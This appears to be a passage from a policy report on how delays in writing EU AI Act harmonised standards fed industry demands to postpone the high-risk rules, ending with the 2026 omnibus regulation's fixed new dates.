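Bitkom describes its membership most clearly. It has more than 2,200 member companies, including over 1,000 medium-sized firms and 500 start-ups. Of its members, 82 per cent have their headquarters in Germany, 8 per cent elsewhere in Europe, 7 per cent in the United States and 3 per cent in other regions. These percentages don't reflect the companies' size or influence, and Bitkom says its members include nearly all the global players.

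DIGITALEUROPE says it represents more than 45,000 businesses that "operate and invest in Europe", a description that also covers foreign companies. BusinessEurope's member federations come from 36 countries, some of them outside the EU.

Multinationals and German exporters both have an interest in selling one product under one set of standards, so the presence of American firms does not by itself explain the associations' position. A small company that sells only in the EU gains less from worldwide compatibility, though it still benefits if it can reuse its ISO 9001 system.

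Critics have mostly focused on who writes the standards. *Making digital regulation work*, a 2025 article on the OECD's AI policy site, says that large multinationals, often from outside Europe, dominate the committees, while small firms have much less say. It warns that the standards may favour established companies and fail to represent European values. Bitkom considers consumers and civil society well represented, but agrees that small firms are not. It says small firms mainly lack experts' time, and suggests fewer full-day meetings and more work in writing. It also wants the standards organisations to publish which companies take part in each working group, a proposal it made almost a year before the European Ombudsman called for more transparency.

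The consumer body ANEC helped write the Europe-specific standard on quality management. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, ANEC's experts contributed from the beginning and pushed for clear requirements that would strengthen consumer protection. Although ANEC supported this one European standard, it could still accept an international text that protected consumers equally well.

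## The 2025 chief executives' letter and the postponement of the high-risk rules

In March 2025, companies still seemed likely to have most of the AI Act's standards a few months before they needed them. *Making digital regulation work* reports that the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, in a study published that month, expected most standards by the end of 2025 or early 2026. The rules for Annex III systems, such as CV-screening software, were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

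By June, DIGITALEUROPE was reporting internal JTC 21 estimates that the first standards might not be ready before mid-2026, or the full set before December 2026. In November, JTC 21's strategic advisory group expected only a few to be ready by mid-2026 and several in late 2026 or 2027, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper published in February.

### Why the standards ran late

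DIGITALEUROPE blames the novelty and complexity of the law for the delay, and says that serious work could begin only after the EU had adopted it. JTC 21 also had to write a quality management standard itself because ISO/IEC 42001 was refused.

European Commission officials found other problems when they reviewed the drafts in February 2025. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission lists the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. It urged CEN and CENELEC to act.

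ANEC, the consumer body, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. Responding to a Commission consultation, ANEC (2025) acknowledged the technical complexity but complained of inefficient management, and of ignorance and "obfuscation" about how standards have to be drafted. It did not say who was responsible. In the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), published by the digital rights network EDRi, 43 organisations and nine individual experts put most of the blame on industry. They cited reports of industry's influence over the standards, but no evidence that companies had slowed the work. ANEC also signed this letter, so the two complaints are not independent.

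Testing the accusation would require knowing who the experts work for, which Corporate Europe Observatory had asked the Commission. JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

The best available evidence is a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. The Commission says the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. But the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission does not say how many experts answered. The independents may also include consultants with corporate clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants such consultants to disclose who their clients are. Even with a reliable headcount,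 it would not be possible to tell who delayed a draft.

In April 2026, Anjinho (2026) asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission could legally demand more transparency from the standards organisations. That November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness and closed the inquiry without finding maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Commission had already rejected the stricter remedy of applying the rules for its own expert groups, arguing that their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that make AI systems. The public still does not know whom the experts work for, so the charge against industry remains unproven.

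### The first demands for more time

In May 2025, Bitkom asked the Commission to postpone the high-risk rules by at least 24 months, for both Annex I and Annex III systems. The German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute had asked for at least 12 months.

DIGITALEUROPE proposed that each requirement apply 12 months after the publication of the standard that covers it, rather than from a fixed date. Companies would use the year to adapt their systems and train staff. A year is plausible, since the German study found that implementing one standard can take six to 12 months. The EU had set a precedent in 2020, when it postponed its medical devices law by a year, partly because too few assessment bodies were ready.

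In the same paper, DIGITALEUROPE asked the EU to delete the Commission's power to adopt common specifications. It argued that companies are less willing to invest in writing standards if the Commission might replace those standards with its own rules.

Together, these two proposals would have given the standards committees power over whether and when parts of the Act applied. If JTC 21 never finished its standard on human oversight, the Act's human oversight requirement would never apply, and the Commission could not fill the gap. Companies send many of the experts who write the standards, so a company that disliked a requirement would have had a reason to let the work drag on. DIGITALEUROPE called timely standards a responsibility that industry shares with the Commission, but its proposal contained no final deadline.

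Deleting common specifications would also have removed one remedy for the problem DIGITALEUROPE was complaining about. The association accepted in a footnote that firms may find other methods of compliance harder than following such specifications. In any case, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications at that stage and might issue guidance instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate.

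### What the chief executives asked for

The best-known demand came on 3 July 2025, in an open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three of her colleagues. The signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act, covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

Press reports differ from the published letter on who signed it. Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, reported that more than 40 companies had signed, including Siemens. The EU AI Champions Initiative, which organised the letter, lists 58 signatories on its website. Six signed for associations or for the initiative itself, and the other 52 for companies such as Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. The list includes Siemens Energy, a separate company from Siemens.

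In the letter, the executives complained mainly about "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations", which they said threatened Europe's ability to compete. They mentioned standards in only one clause, which welcomed talk of postponement "as relevant guidelines and standards continue to be developed". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the group also wanted enforcement to wait until practical standards were in place, and quoted a sentence about "strategic implementation". The letter on the initiative's website contains neither that request nor the quoted sentence.

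The executives wanted the two-year delay to give companies time to implement the Act and the EU time to simplify it. Missing standards are a reason to give companies more time. But simplification means changing the law, and the executives would have wanted that even if JTC 21 had finished the standards on time.

The argument about missing standards also does not cover the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to apply in August 2025, a month after the letter. The missing document for those rules was a voluntary code of practice that the Commission had arranged separately from JTC 21's work.

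General Catalyst, an investment firm, leads the initiative. It wants European industry to adopt AI faster, and investors in AI companies could benefit from later or lighter regulation. The executives' complaints may still be right, but this interest matters when judging the evidence on costs, because General Catalyst's institute co-published the German study. The study's first author, Robert Kilian, signed the letter for the German AI Association, and Mistral, one of the companies interviewed for the study, also signed.

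### How much the cost figures show

The study is based on interviews with 23 leading European AI providers. Such interviews can show what worries companies, but 23 selected firms are too few to give a reliable average cost for the whole market. The providers were also estimating the cost of following standards that did not yet exist.

Industry associations later used a figure from the study in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), which put the initial cost for a small or medium-sized firm at €600,000, compared with up to €319,000 in the Commission's impact assessment. They said the higher cost would reduce such firms' profits by 30 to 40 per cent.

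A footnote attributes part of the €600,000 to external certification (more than €200,000), compliance staff (about €100,000 a year) and 10 to 20 per cent of managers' time. The associations describe the total as initial, although the staff costs recur every year. The certification costs do not apply to every company, since some, such as the CV company, can legally assess their own software.

More importantly, companies would have to pay most of these costs to comply with the Act even if every standard were ready. They are a better argument for simplifying the law than for waiting for standards. A postponement delays the costs, and reduces them only if the standards or later amendments make compliance cheaper.

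### Whether companies could comply without standards

ANEC replied that standards are voluntary and therefore "not a precondition for legal obligations". It argued that companies are used to working under laws while standards are still in development, and that people already face the risks the Act addresses. DIGITALEUROPE, however, wrote in February 2026 that compliance was "not realistically possible" without standards, guidance and working authorities. In June 2025 it had acknowledged that the Act lets companies demonstrate compliance by means other than standards.

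Without a standard, the CV company could still compare how often its software wrongly rejects applicants with and without career breaks, and correct the difference. It could also keep logs, let recruiters overrule the software and document its reasons for each choice. It would not know whether an authority would accept its tests or the error rate it considered tolerable. It could comply, but it would risk having to redo the work.

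Small firms have the strongest case for waiting, because they are less able to take this risk. The DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, called harmonised standards "the only clear path" for them in *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a joint letter to the Commission. The alliance asked for a delay until at least August 2027, and until six months after all the relevant standards, guidance and regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) were ready. Its minimum delay was a year shorter than Bitkom's, but the second condition had no end date.

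For some systems, a missing standard also changes the procedure for conformity assessment, which Article 43 of the Act sets out:

| Type of system | Effect of a missing standard on the procedure |
|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, including recruitment | None: the provider assesses its own system in any case |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider must use an outside assessor, unless it can follow common specifications |
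| Annex I products | The product's own law sets the procedure, but the manufacturer may lose an option to assess the product itself |

A company that sells facial recognition, for example, may assess its own system if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover the requirements. Without them, it has to pay an outside assessor, known as a notified body, and may have to wait for one. Notified bodies could also be in short supply for products. DIGITALEUROPE reported that only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices planned to seek approval under the AI Act.

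The claim that firms cannot comply without standards is too broad. The rules for general-purpose models, for example, have applied since August 2025 with a code of practice and no harmonised standards, although the Commission was not due to start enforcing them until 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones. The claim is strongest for biometric systems, some products and small firms.

### From refusal to postponement

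The Commission rejected the executives' request the next day. "There is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, according to the IAPP. Some governments also wanted a delay. Poland had suggested a pause at a ministerial meeting in early June, and the Czech Republic had asked for at least two years. Another Commission spokesperson said all options remained open for the package of digital simplifications due later that year.

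On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement after all in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The proposal linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of harmonised standards and other support, as the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. The rules would apply to Annex III systems no later than December 2027 and to Annex I systems no later than August 2028. The Commission could bring these dates forward if it decided earlier that companies had adequate support.

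The Commission's proposal resembled DIGITALEUROPE's automatic rule, but it set latest dates for the law to apply, and standards could only make it apply sooner. DIGITALEUROPE's rule would have let late standards delay the law indefinitely.

In its *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), published the same day, BusinessEurope welcomed the "flexibility" and asked lawmakers to strengthen it. DIGITALEUROPE objected in February 2026 that companies could not plan around dates that depended on a Commission decision, and asked for fixed starting dates of December 2027 and August 2028.

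DIGITALEUROPE also wanted the delay in a separate law. The omnibus combined the new dates with other amendments, so Parliament and the Council had to agree on everything before August 2026 or the original date would take effect. It feared that they would rush the amendments, and wanted time to press for bigger changes, such as moving machinery and radio equipment out of the Act's direct scope.

On 12 March, 48 associations, including Bitkom and DIGITALEUROPE, repeated the request for a separate law in their joint statement. BusinessEurope did not sign, but some national business federations did, including Germany's BDI. The associations pointed out that Parliament had approved a similar delay to sustainability rules within about five weeks of the Commission's proposal in 2025. Their case is based mostly on overlapping product laws and compliance costs, and the main text of the statement does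 not mention missing standards.

Parliament and the Council kept the delay and the amendments together but dropped the conditional trigger. Ireland had argued that fixed dates were essential for legal certainty, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a collection of governments' comments. A Parliament spokesperson later confirmed to the law firm Pinsent Masons that the negotiators had chosen fixed dates to make the rules clearer and more predictable.

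The European Parliament and Council adopted the resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, six days before the Annex III rules would have applied. The preamble lists delayed standards among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems. But the new dates do not depend on standards being ready, so if the standard on human oversight is still missing in December 2027, the CV company will have to meet the requirement anyway. ANEC lost the argument over delay, but standards remain voluntary aids under the law.

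### What industry asked for and what it got

The law firm William Fry's summary, *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached*, gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The table compares the main demands with the result.

| Demand | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|
| German study, March 2025 | August 2027 or later | August 2028 or later |
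| Bitkom, May 2025 | August 2028 or later | August 2029 or later |
| DIGITALEUROPE, June 2025 | 12 months after each standard | 12 months after each standard |
| Chief executives, July 2025 | August 2028 | No separate date |
| DIGITALEUROPE, February 2026 | December 2027 | August 2028 |
| Adopted law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules were postponed by 16 months for Annex III systems and by 12 months for Annex I systems. Bitkom had asked for at least 24 months for both. DIGITALEUROPE got the dates it had asked for in February 2026, but not the separate law it had requested. The chief executives did not get a postponement of the duties on general-purpose models.

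The law also gives firms some help that does not depend on standards. All small and medium-sized firms can now use the simplified form of quality management that the original Act reserved for the smallest companies. But the preamble calls on the Commission to request further standards for products covered by both the AI Act and another product law, which will add to the committees' work.

For quality management, the fixed date of 2 December 2027 gives providers of Annex III systems slightly more time than the rule DIGITALEUROPE proposed in June 2025, which would have given them 12 months from a standard's citation. The Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026, so that period would have ended in October 2027. For providers to get the same 12 months for the other requirements, the Commission would have had to cite the relevant standards by 2 December 2026. All of those standards were still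 in development in late October.
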